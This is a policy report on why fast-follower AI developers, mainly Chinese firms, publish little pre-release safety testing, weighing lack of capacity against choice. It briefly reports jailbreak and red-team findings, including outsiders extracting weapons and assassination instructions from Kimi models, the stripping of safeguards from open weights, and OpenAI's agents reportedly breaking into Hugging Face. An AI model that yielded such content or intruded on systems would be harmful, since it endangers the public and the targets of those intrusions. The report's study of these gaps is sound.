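# Safety capacity gaps at fast-follower and newer frontier AI developers

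## Fast-follower developers and the safety work they are said to skip

A fast follower is an AI developer that trails the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day, by months and builds largely on methods that others have shown to work. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent fit this description, as does Mistral in France. xAI, Elon Musk's American company, is a less clear case because it is young but has at times matched the frontier.

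Critics say fast-follower developers release strong models with far less published safety work than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. DeepSeek did publish a risk policy in December 2026, but Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies came with published safety-test results. Where results are missing, the company may have run the tests and not published the outcome, or it may not have run them, either because it lacked the means or because it chose not to. A lack of means and a choice not to test call for quite different remedies.

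### Who the developers are

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, writes that the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of companies in China build competitive models. These include DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Moonshot AI, a start-up backed by Alibaba, makes Kimi. Alibaba also makes its own model family, Qwen, and Tencent and MiniMax have their own models.

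Most of the specialist companies are recent. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Mistral and xAI all started in 2023, MiniMax in 2021 and Z.ai in 2019. Alibaba and Tencent date from the late 1990s and already had large businesses when they began developing language models. "Newer" therefore describes some of the eight much better than others. Z.ai released its first GLM models in March 2021 and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests American and Chinese models.

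### How far behind they are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on that index by an average of four months. Developers of open-weight models publish the model parameters for download and then can't control how others run or modify the models. Most of the Chinese companies' best-known models have had open weights. A longer Epoch AI series, which starts in 2023 and covers both open and closed Chinese models, shows them trailing US models by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

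CAISI's tests give similar figures. It judged GLM-5.2, new in June 2026, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of roughly six months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI's April 2026 tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. DeepSeek had presented that model as roughly equal to the American models of the time. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index also shows a gap, but a steady one rather than the widening one CAISI reports.

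Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the best Chinese models only about 3% behind the American ones on the benchmarks they use, down from 9% in May 2026, according to Inc. Russia. This need not contradict the other figures. When the best models already score near the maximum on a test, a difference of a few percentage points can correspond to several months of progress. Developers can also tune their models to public tests in a way that they cannot for private ones. At the pessimistic end, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

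The figures for Mistral and xAI are older. Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, close to a Claude model Anthropic released about seven months earlier. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 147.4, slightly above OpenAI's o3 from that April, though the difference is well within the margin of error. On that evidence, xAI was not months behind any other developer in mid-2025.

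A lag of four to nine months is a fair working figure for the leading Chinese developers, but their models still need serious testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art as frontier, so a fast follower can be a frontier developer too. An overall average can also hide a strength in one dangerous field. For cyber skills, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

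### What safety work around a release consists of

The work starts with a threat model, which describes who might do serious harm with the model and how. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that by late 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their models were close to being truly dangerous, most notably by helping novices make biological weapons. Such a warning is too vague to test until someone specifies what the novice already knows, what equipment they have and which step currently stops them.

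The next step is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can materially help with that harm. Much of the work is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability so that the result is not an underestimate. Testers give it tools, let it make many attempts and improve the instructions when it fails. The result can depend on the testing budget. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, its researchers found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. A tester who stopped after spending $50 might well have reported that the model could not do it.

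The developer then trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and monitors use so that staff can spot and ban abusive users. Good practice is to test these safeguards too, by having people try to get round them (red-teaming). Capability tests don't show whether the safeguards work. A model that can help with an attack may refuse reliably, or it may refuse in ordinary use but give way easily to a determined user.

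After both sets of results are in, the company decides whether to release the model, to whom and in what form. Some companies base this decision on a safety framework, a written policy on which risks to test for, which results count as too dangerous and what to do about them. A framework is useful largely because the company sets its limits before it sees the results, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

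A model card is the document a developer releases with a model to describe it and its tests. Some companies call a longer version a system card. Outsiders depend on this document, but it can make a developer's safety work look better or worse than it was. The card for DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, mentioned no safety evaluation before deployment. Transformer said that skipping such tests would be extremely irresponsible, but conceded that DeepSeek might have run them and withheld the results. DeepSeek says that it carries out safety assessments and red-teaming throughout development, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. That assurance names no tests and includes no results, so outsiders have almost nothing to check.

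Safety work continues after release. Users find uses that the testers did not think of, and developers change the software around the model, so an assessment's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues note. Mint reports that Moonshot AI began a review of its Kimi models only after outside researchers had used them to obtain instructions for assassinations and biological weapons. If a model is closed, its developer can follow such a review with a fix that reaches every user.

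### Why open weights raise the stakes of testing early

A company that runs a closed model can add filters when it learns of a problem, but a developer that publishes open weights cannot add them to copies people have already downloaded. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains that anyone who has downloaded a model such as GLM-5.2 can remove its safety controls, retrain it for a particular task and run it without any commercial provider. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that filters on the developer's website do not necessarily come with the downloaded files, so testing the public chatbot is not enough. The developer also cannot take the files back. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after its release to be able to produce child sexual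 abuse material. The original was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate.

Safety therefore depends almost entirely on what the developer learns before it uploads the files. Until then, it can decide not to publish or to publish a less capable version, but both options require test results before release. According to Actualno, Alibaba and Tencent have done something like the second by releasing advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities.

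A follower's open release may be the first time that anyone can use a capability without the developer's controls, even if the leaders released an equally capable model half a year earlier. The leaders' models were closed, so their makers could refuse requests and ban users. The earlier release still gives some reason to think the follower's model adds little danger, and Transformer thought it unlikely that V3.2 was capable enough to be dangerous. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed systems. It saw some of its largest recorded jumps in cyber capability in two closed models in April 2026. If a lag of six to seven months holds, open-weight models will reach that level in October or November 2026, which leaves defenders little time.

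Open models also have defensive uses. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. In either case, a developer that has not tested its model does not know which abilities it is giving attackers and defenders.

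### What a developer needs in order to do the work

In this report, safety capacity has five parts: expertise, staff, routines, computing power and access to sensitive test material. A developer that lacks just one of these may be unable to do the safety work.

Expertise means knowing what to test and how to interpret the result. A company with excellent machine-learning engineers and no virologists can run a published biology quiz on its model and get a score, but it cannot tell whether the model's advice would get anyone past the hard steps in a laboratory.

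Staffing is a separate constraint, since one expert cannot test five models at once. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. Small teams are also vulnerable to departures. Norman Mu left his role as xAI's safety team lead in December 2025, and a young team can lose much of its knowledge when it loses one such person.

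Routines are the procedures that make testing happen every time, such as a date in the release schedule, a named person who signs off, and a rule about what stops a launch. Without them, a company may test one model thoroughly and ship the next one untested because the launch was moved a week earlier.

Elicitation uses the most computing power because a model may need thousands of long attempts. Safety tests use chips that are also needed for training and for paying customers, and Qian reports that shortages already leave researchers at Chinese laboratories less free to try new ideas.

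Access to sensitive test material is the hardest part of safety testing to buy. Questions that can measure whether a model gives real help with a pathogen are themselves hazardous, so the people who hold them do not put them online. A developer without a trusted partner has to use public substitutes, which its model may have seen in training. In a mild example from ordinary capability testing, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on private tests than DeepSeek's own technical report suggested.

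### Unable or unwilling

The capacity explanation holds that a developer omits a safety measure because it cannot yet carry it out well. There are good reasons to take this seriously. A follower can learn how to build a strong model from published papers and other companies' open releases, but Brundage and colleagues stress that much of the detail about safety and security stays confidential, often legitimately, and takes expert judgment to interpret. Knowledge of how to build models therefore spreads faster than knowledge of how to test them. Hiring people with the missing expertise is also hard. Qian puts pay at Chinese laboratories at roughly an eighth of the level at American ones. A company might therefore want to test for biological risks but have nobody who could do it properly. If lack of capacity is the main cause, training, shared tools and outside testers should produce more safety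 work fairly quickly.

According to the choice explanation, a developer could carry out the measure, or could acquire the means, but decides not to. Several of the companies clearly do not lack resources. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, but CAISI put its market value at $65 billion in July 2026, and the company was planning a second listing to raise more capital. xAI does not appear to be short of computing power. Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, give Grok 4 more than seven times the training computation of GPT-5. These developers also cannot credibly say that they were never told what was expected. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that in December 2024 DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies promised to red-team their models for severe threats, to be open about capabilities and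 limitations, and to set up internal structures for safety. Such promises are easy to make, and they do not prove that the companies had the means to keep them.

The incentives also favor the explanation that these developers choose to skip safety work. Results on public capability benchmarks very directly affect Z.ai's share price, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. A dangerous-capability test brings in no customers, and a bad result may delay the launch. A manager with a fixed number of engineers and chips could therefore keep postponing safety work without being hostile to it.

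Other possible explanations are that a developer believes openness itself makes AI safer, doubts that the usual tests and safeguards work, or does work that officials prefer to keep secret.

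## How inability differs from choice, in theory

Regulators of factories, nursing homes and trucking firms have long had to work out why a company breaks a rule before deciding how to respond. In 1984 the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz drew on interviews with American regulators and businesses to set out three explanations. Some companies are calculators, which break a rule when obeying it costs more than the likely penalty. Some object on principle because they think the rule is unreasonable. Others are incompetent. They might be willing to comply, but nobody has the knowledge or makes sure the work gets done.

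Each explanation suggests a different remedy: penalties for calculators, negotiation with objectors and education for the incompetent. Kagan and Scholz found that a remedy chosen for the wrong cause is counterproductive. For example, an AI developer with no biologists may stop publishing its biological tests if a government threatens to fine it for poor ones. Free training will change little at a developer that has the biologists but prefers to launch early.

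The choice explanation covers both calculators and objectors. A developer that publishes open weights because it believes openness makes AI safer might respond to evidence of misuse, but probably not to a subsidy. But a developer's stated principles are weak evidence of its motives. Kagan and Scholz noted that managers who break a rule to save money may later persuade themselves that the rule was unreasonable.

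They also mention a case that closely resembles a skipped AI evaluation. Firestone did not run the full range of tests on a new line of tyres, apparently in part because its sales officials were worried about losing more ground to foreign competitors. As a large tyre manufacturer, Firestone almost certainly had the ability to test them.

The interviews can't show how common each type of company is, and Kagan and Scholz did not claim that their sample was representative. *Ideology, Hegemony, and Empiricism* (Pearce and Tombs, 1990) criticised the view that companies are mostly "political citizens" who sometimes err, and that their offences therefore need to be regulated differently from other law-breaking.

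### The argument from limited capacity

An influential version of the capacity explanation comes from research on treaties. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states seldom break treaties in wilful disregard of their obligations. More often, they say, violations occur because the wording is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the changes the treaty requires take time.

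Their best example of limited capacity is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer. It required governments to report their consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals each year, which meant they first had to collect the figures. Four years after the signing, only about half of the member states had fully complied. Experts appointed by the members found that most of the others were developing countries, and that most of these could not comply without technical help.

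Chayes and Chayes also point out that a duty to refrain from something requires much less capacity than a duty to do something. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, whereas dismantling a nuclear arsenal takes money and technical knowledge. The same distinction helps in judging AI developers. A company needs expertise to run a sound dangerous-capability evaluation. It needs almost none to hold back model weights until someone has tested them, publish results it already has, or admit that it ran no tests. A lack of expertise is therefore a poor excuse for failing to do these things.

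Commitments can be ambiguous too. The seventeen Chinese companies that promised in December 2024 to red-team their models for severe threats could disagree in good faith about how much testing that requires. One might consider an afternoon of trying hostile prompts enough. An assessment made soon after such a promise can also mislead, since even a willing company needs time to organise the work.

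Chayes and Chayes acknowledge a large weakness in the argument. They do not think anyone can measure how well states comply with treaties in general, so they treat a tendency to comply as a working assumption because it is useful for improving compliance. That assumption is not evidence that AI developers would do more safety work if they could. They also accept that some states signed human rights treaties with no serious intention of keeping them. The capacity argument also does not fit every treaty. Statistical analysis of the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, an agreement on air pollution, found no positive effect of political capacity on compliance.

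### Easy promises and hard ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, object that a good record of compliance may only show that states promised very little. They compare relying on such a record to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost three-quarters of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than a rival orchestra, because it has switched to easier music. A school board that counted only the mistakes would wrongly conclude that rehearsals are useless.

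To correct for this, Downs and colleagues look at the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They model two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. A deeper promised cut increases the temptation to cheat, so the threatened retaliation has to last longer. In their example, a threat of two periods of retaliation can support a 5% cut, but even a threat of permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

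An AI company that promises to reduce its chatbot's insults will probably keep the promise, because its customers want that too. Keeping it is very weak evidence that the company would hold back its most important model of the year over a worrying biological result.

Downs and colleagues also dispute the claim that a lack of capacity explains most failures to comply. Members of international fisheries commissions often ignored the agreed limits. Monitoring catches is expensive, but developed states were often the main violators, and Downs and colleagues report that scholars agree these states could have managed the monitoring if they had thought it was in their interest. The states saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen when other countries would probably ignore the rules. A developer that expects its rivals to release untested models is in a similar position.

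Downs and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples, not typical cases, so they do not establish that incapacity is rare. But they do show that lack of capacity is too convenient an excuse to accept without asking what the party could afford. All of this work also needs care when applied to AI, because it mostly concerns binding obligations. Many AI safety measures are voluntary, so a developer that omits one may not be breaking any rule.

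### Why published knowledge is not enough

Even a willing company with money may be unable to use what others have learned. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that a company needs related knowledge of its own before it can recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. Among other evidence, they cite a psychology experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because the Pascal students better understood the underlying concepts.

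A developer needs more than a published test method to be able to test its models. If a model fails to complete a simulated cyberattack, an experienced team would check whether one of the model's tools was broken or the instructions were unclear. A team running its first such test might skip these checks and record that the model is safe.

Companies can't easily solve this by hiring. Cohen and Levinthal think new staff, consultants and acquisitions are of limited use when the knowledge has to be combined with the company's other activities, because much of what matters is specific to the company and people learn it only by working there. A single specialist is often not enough either, since colleagues need some background to understand what the specialist tells them. A developer that hires a virologist still needs engineers who can turn her questions into a working test and managers who understand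 what a bad result means. This is probably less of a problem for testing a finished model than for changing how a model is trained, so an outside evaluator may be able to help with testing sooner.

A company that fails to invest early in a fast-moving field may never catch up, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. Without earlier knowledge, the company doesn't understand the signs that the field has become important, so it sees no reason to invest, and each later step is more expensive. A company therefore needs some capacity already to judge what more capacity would be worth.

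Companies that lack safety capacity tend to react to failures rather than anticipate them. Moonshot AI decided to review its Kimi models only after outsiders had obtained dangerous instructions from them, which fits this pattern. But a company that understood the risk and waited to see whether anyone complained would have done the same.

Lockout also depends heavily on the developer's ignorance, which is hard to claim after signing a commitment to red-team for severe threats. The developer might still underestimate how difficult it is to elicit a model's capabilities well.

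### Capacity is itself bought

Inability is hard to separate from choice mainly because companies decide how much capacity to have. Cohen and Levinthal treat this capacity as an investment that grows when a company has more to gain from learning. A company that expects little gain may reasonably decide not to learn.

A developer that can't run a biological evaluation before a release may have decided a year earlier not to hire anyone who could. By then the inability is real, and staff couldn't produce a sound test in time even if the chief executive ordered one. But if the company had the money to close the gap and spent it on something else, the gap is partly a choice. It may not be entirely a choice, because even a company with money can't quickly hire scarce specialists or get access to hazardous test questions.

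How long a gap in testing lasts can help distinguish inability from choice. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes a year to recruit a small team, obtain test material and run a first proper trial. A company with fifty employees whose models went from mediocre to near-frontier in six months could miss important tests even if its managers acted at once. If the tests are still missing three years and a dozen releases later, lack of capacity is no longer a convincing explanation on its own. The gap should be measured from when the company had both the money and a reason to expect dangerous capabilities, which may be well after its founding.

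DeepSeek published its risk policy in December 2026, nearly two years after its model drew worldwide attention in late January 2025. That is a long time to write a policy, but less clearly a long time to build a team that can carry one out.

A gap can also persist despite real investment, because stronger models need harder tests. So it helps to compare safety spending with other spending over the same period. If a company expanded its capabilities research tenfold and added nobody to its safety team, it fairly clearly prioritized capabilities over safety.

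### An illustrative cost calculation

Even a developer that has the capacity has to pay to use it. These invented numbers show how the costs interact, though real costs vary widely. A developer releases six models a year and spends $3m a year maintaining an evaluation programme, or $0.5m per release. Testing each model costs another $0.2m. The tests also delay each release by ten days, and each day costs $0.3m in lost business.

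| Cost per release | Ten days' delay | One day's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the yearly programme | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Work on the individual model | $0.2m | $0.2m |
| Delay | $3.0m | $0.3m |
| Total | $3.7m | $1.0m |
| Saving if the first two costs halve | $0.35m (9%) | $0.35m (35%) |

Cheaper tools reduce a developer's total cost by a larger share when delay costs less. Shared tools that halve the first two costs save $0.35m in both cases, which is 35% of the total when the delay is one day but only about 9% when it is ten. Even if the tools and staff were free, the developer with a ten-day delay would save only 19%, whereas halving its delay would save 41%.

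A small saving can still be decisive for a developer that values the tests at just under their cost. A fall in cost from $3.7m to $3.35m per release makes the tests worth doing for a developer that values them at $3.5m, but makes no difference to one that values them at $2m.

Both explanations also apply to a developer's losses from delay. The length of the delay depends partly on capacity, because a practised team works faster and can start on an early version of the model. The loss per day depends mostly on competition, and training the team will not reduce it.

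Regulators can use the cost of delay to encourage compliance. Downs and colleagues describe how oil tankers discharged far more oil than the rules allowed until an international agreement required special ballast tanks. Ports could detain tankers without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fines. Compliance with the equipment rule was almost perfect, though detention doesn't fully explain this, because the rule was also easier to check than discharges at sea. If a comparable rule barred AI developers from releasing a model before an adequate test, the risk of delay would give them a reason to prepare for testing early instead of skipping it.

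### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations lead to different expectations about how developers behave when their circumstances change.

| What happens | If lack of capacity is the main cause | If choice is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Someone offers free help | The developer accepts, and the missing tests soon appear | The developer declines, or accepts only help that can't delay a release or embarrass it |
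| The law requires the tests | Compliance starts slowly, with mistakes and requests for guidance | Compliance comes quickly once the penalty exceeds the cost, and stops at the legal minimum |
| The developer grows richer | Safety work grows too, after a lag for hiring and training | Safety work stays flat while other spending grows |
| The developer makes a partial effort | It does the easy tests and does the hard ones badly or not at all | It does tests that customers value well, and omits or withholds those that could stop a launch |

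None of these signs is conclusive. A developer that skipped tests because of their cost may accept free ones, and a developer in lockout may refuse help because it can't judge what the help is worth. Offering free testing on condition that the results become public would be more informative, because willing developers have little reason to refuse apart from concerns about confidentiality. Experiments in other industries have tested more directly what happens when someone supplies missing expertise.

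A legal duty may also strengthen the position of employees who already wanted to do the tests. Corporate safety managers told Kagan and Scholz that supervisors cooperated more readily when the managers could say that the law required a measure. If a company improved quickly after a new law, that would show that it had the means, but not that everyone in it had been unwilling.

Wealth is a slow and imprecise indicator of inability. A richer developer is usually also more visible, so its safety work may grow because of public pressure. The missing parts of a partial effort are more informative. A developer that publishes detailed coding results but a poor biological test may lack biologists. If it has a sound biological test but doesn't publish the result, lack of expertise is unlikely to be the problem. The same company may be unable to take one measure and unwilling to take another, so it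 makes more sense to assess each measure separately than to label the whole company.

### Who holds which view of DeepSeek

The clearest statement of the choice explanation is *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Pearl, Brock and Kumar argue that DeepSeek's model sacrifices robust security to the Chinese Communist Party's desire for speed and influence. By contrast, they describe Western companies as investing heavily in security and working with government testers.

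CSIS's main evidence is how the model behaved. It cites tests by the technology company Cisco in which DeepSeek's model blocked none of the harmful prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 86% and Google's Gemini 64%. The difference is striking, but a developer that did not know how to build good safeguards could produce the same result as one that did not bother. CSIS offers no evidence about DeepSeek's staff, expertise or safety budget, or about any decision to cut protections. It also attributes the motive to the Party without showing how the Party's wishes shaped the company's work. CSIS may be right about the motive, but its evidence does not establish it.

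Transformer leaves open whether DeepSeek tested V3.2 privately, but it calls the company's conduct "apparent negligence" and treats skipped testing as a decision. A negligent company may never have weighed the cost of testing, however, so negligence would put DeepSeek closer to Kagan and Scholz's incompetent organisation than to their calculator.

The main evidence for the capacity explanation is DeepSeek's small staff and the low pay at Chinese laboratories. These facts make a shortage of expertise plausible, but they do not show that it caused any particular omission. If DeepSeek does carry out the safety assessments it claims, a shortage of testers would not explain why it published so few of the results.

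## What the developers publish and what outside testers find

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm found published safety results for only 31 of the models, and only nine (1.1%) had them by launch day. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The other 13 presumably came with a safety statement too vague to count.

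### How SemiAnalysis counted

Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site, describes the method. The list contains 741 models meant for products and 116 research models. The researchers recorded each model's release date and licence, and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results. A document counted if it gave a figure or a substantive finding about harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). A general statement that the company had evaluated the model did not count.

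The percentage depends heavily on how variants are counted. SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A developer that releases one large model with nine smaller versions, and publishes a thorough test of only the large one, therefore gets credit for one release in ten, although it has tested the model that matters most. The rule is defensible because a smaller version may refuse less reliably than the original, and a version tuned for programming may be better at cyberattacks. But 3.6% is a poor estimate of how often these companies publish results for their most important models. SemiAnalysis also warned against ranking companies by their percentages, because the companies name and divide their versions differently.

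However, the count treats a toxicity score the same as a full test for biological weapons, so the share of releases with a published dangerous-capability evaluation is probably well below 3.6%. SemiAnalysis also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding is more useful than the percentage because it does not depend on how many small versions each company released.

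SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some major launches, but they also release minor versions and might score far below 100% under the same rule.

OpenAI's record for GPT-5 helps show what a Chinese developer's model card lacks. According to Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI ran its final safety tests on the version it released. The biological tests included long questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, problems in virology laboratory work, and questions from the company Gryphon Scientific about practical know-how. OpenAI then treated GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry under its own safety framework.

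Gryphon's questions are unpublished, so a newer developer would need an agreement with whoever holds them to run that test. Other parts of OpenAI's list are easier to imitate, including laboratory troubleshooting questions that OpenAI adapted from published work. Lack of access could therefore explain a gap in a developer's biological testing, but it is unlikely to explain the absence of any biological test.

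Of the 31 Chinese releases with results, 22 had results that appeared only after launch. Someone tested those models and wrote up the results, so the company had at least some of the necessary expertise. It may have lacked a routine for testing before release, or it may have had the result in time and preferred to launch without it. For an open-weight model, a result that arrives after launch is too late to inform the decision to release the weights.

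### What the Chinese companies promised

Seven of the nine companies in the count had signed the Chinese safety commitments of December 2024. They are Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot AI and StepFun were not among the first seventeen signatories.

The first promise in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) is largely about capacity, according to an unofficial English translation. Each company agrees to name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialised teams to assess risks, and manage those risks throughout development and deployment. In the second promise, it agrees to have red-teaming experts rigorously test its models before each release or update. A company that kept both promises would have safety staff, expertise and routines. If a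 signatory still had no safety team two years later, it would have broken a specific commitment, whatever the reason.

The text is less demanding on dangerous capabilities than Singer's summary, which mentions red-teaming for severe threats. For large models, the testing promise prioritizes general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. It does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks. A company that checked whether its chatbot gives sound medical advice could reasonably say it had kept this promise. A separate promise on research does mention "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents. Still, a signature is weaker evidence than it first appears that a company knew others expected it to test for catastrophic misuse.

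The promise on transparency is also easy to keep. Companies agree to disclose their safety measures and to inform the public about capabilities, limitations and potential risks, but they do not agree to publish test results. A signatory could keep this promise and still have most of its models among the 813. The commitments also set no deadlines and no level of risk at which a company must stop. They are shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues, who ask how far an agreement makes its members depart from what they would have done anyway.

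An extended version followed in July 2025. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, presented it with several partners at a conference in Shanghai. The new text added promises to prevent frontier risks and increase international cooperation. CAICT said it would work with the signatories to put the promises into practice through disclosure and verification by testing. The companies had almost fourteen months to respond before SemiAnalysis's count ended, but the low total does not show how they responded because it combines their recent models with releases going back to 2021.

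### What happened to the Seoul commitments

The Chinese text resembles earlier commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that sixteen companies signed them, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). xAI also signed. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks.

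This commits a company to more than the Chinese text does. Singer describes the Seoul commitments as fundamentally about red lines, and the Chinese ones as stronger on data, infrastructure and open-source releases. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory at Seoul, although the organisers had approached others. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, contributed a statement to the UK government's announcement, so the company's leadership knew about the commitments.

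Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates the companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller safety frameworks by July 2026. The institute found that these frameworks had "weak teeth" and that some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Mistral and Z.ai are not among the five, which suggests they had done less but does not prove that they had written nothing.

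xAI's inclusion is a problem for the simplest version of the capacity explanation, because the company dates only from 2023 and still managed to produce a framework. But a framework takes far less work than the tests it describes. The institute also notes that the companies were writing as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the Seoul promise may not have been what moved them.

The better-documented signatories can cite work they have done as well as policies. OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) lists risk assessments with two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, rewards for people who reported security flaws, and several rounds of external red-teaming. The update is OpenAI's own account of how well it kept its promises, but it names its partners, so an outsider can ask them whether the work took place.

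### Not tested, not written up, or withheld

When a model has no published result, the company may not have run a test, may have run one without writing it up, or may have written a report and kept it private. These cases look the same to outsiders, but the missing capacity differs in each.

| What happened inside the company | Capacity that may be missing | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
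| It ran no test | Expertise, staff, routines, computing power or access to test material | Managers did not want the cost or the delay |
| It ran a test but did not write it up | Mainly staff time and routines | Managers did not want a record of a bad result |
| It wrote a report but withheld it | Usually none | Worries about officials, investors or customers, or details that could help an attacker |

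A small company might test a model without writing up the results. An engineer could spend two days trying harmful requests on a new model and tell a colleague about the worst answers, and the colleague could then adjust the training. The model may well be safer, but without a record nobody can check the work, and whoever tests the next model has to start again. The company needs someone with time to record the testing and a rule requiring it, neither of which takes rare expertise.

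A company that has already written a report needs almost no further capacity to publish it. It may have to remove hazardous details first, but that is much less work than the test itself. However, a company may withhold a report because its staff know the test was poor, in which case withholding it hides a lack of expertise.

The main clue about DeepSeek's testing is a September 2025 report in the South China Morning Post, based on unnamed sources, that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks without publishing the results. Chang and Hsiao's summary of the story, *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, adds that the scope and timing of the evaluation remained unknown and that attempts to get a comment from DeepSeek failed. The essay *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* mentions an anonymous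 claim that DeepSeek runs undisclosed tests for dangerous capabilities, but this adds little because it may come from the same source.

If the report is right, DeepSeek had enough expertise and staff by September 2025 to run some kind of evaluation. Three months later it released V3.2 with a model card that mentioned no safety evaluation. If so, the omission looks more like a decision about what to publish than a lack of expertise, though the evaluation may have been thin or covered only earlier models.

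DeepSeek has people who can write up a safety test, judging by how openly and in how much detail it describes its training data, including unflattering facts. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that records what AI companies disclose, quotes the company's account of the data behind its V3 base model. In that account, DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages it collected contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models.

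Some safety results don't show how each company scored. CAICT published its first AI safety evaluations in April 2024, but ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a newsletter issue that follows up on Chinese safety benchmarks, indicates that CAICT does not attribute scores to companies. A competent tester has done the work in these cases, so lack of capacity cannot explain why the public doesn't know how each company did.

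Since 2023, China has required developers to file public-facing AI models with regulators before launch. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 of these filings and found that they list model families rather than versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, so outsiders cannot use the official register to find out whether anyone assessed a particular update either.

### Does official caution keep results private?

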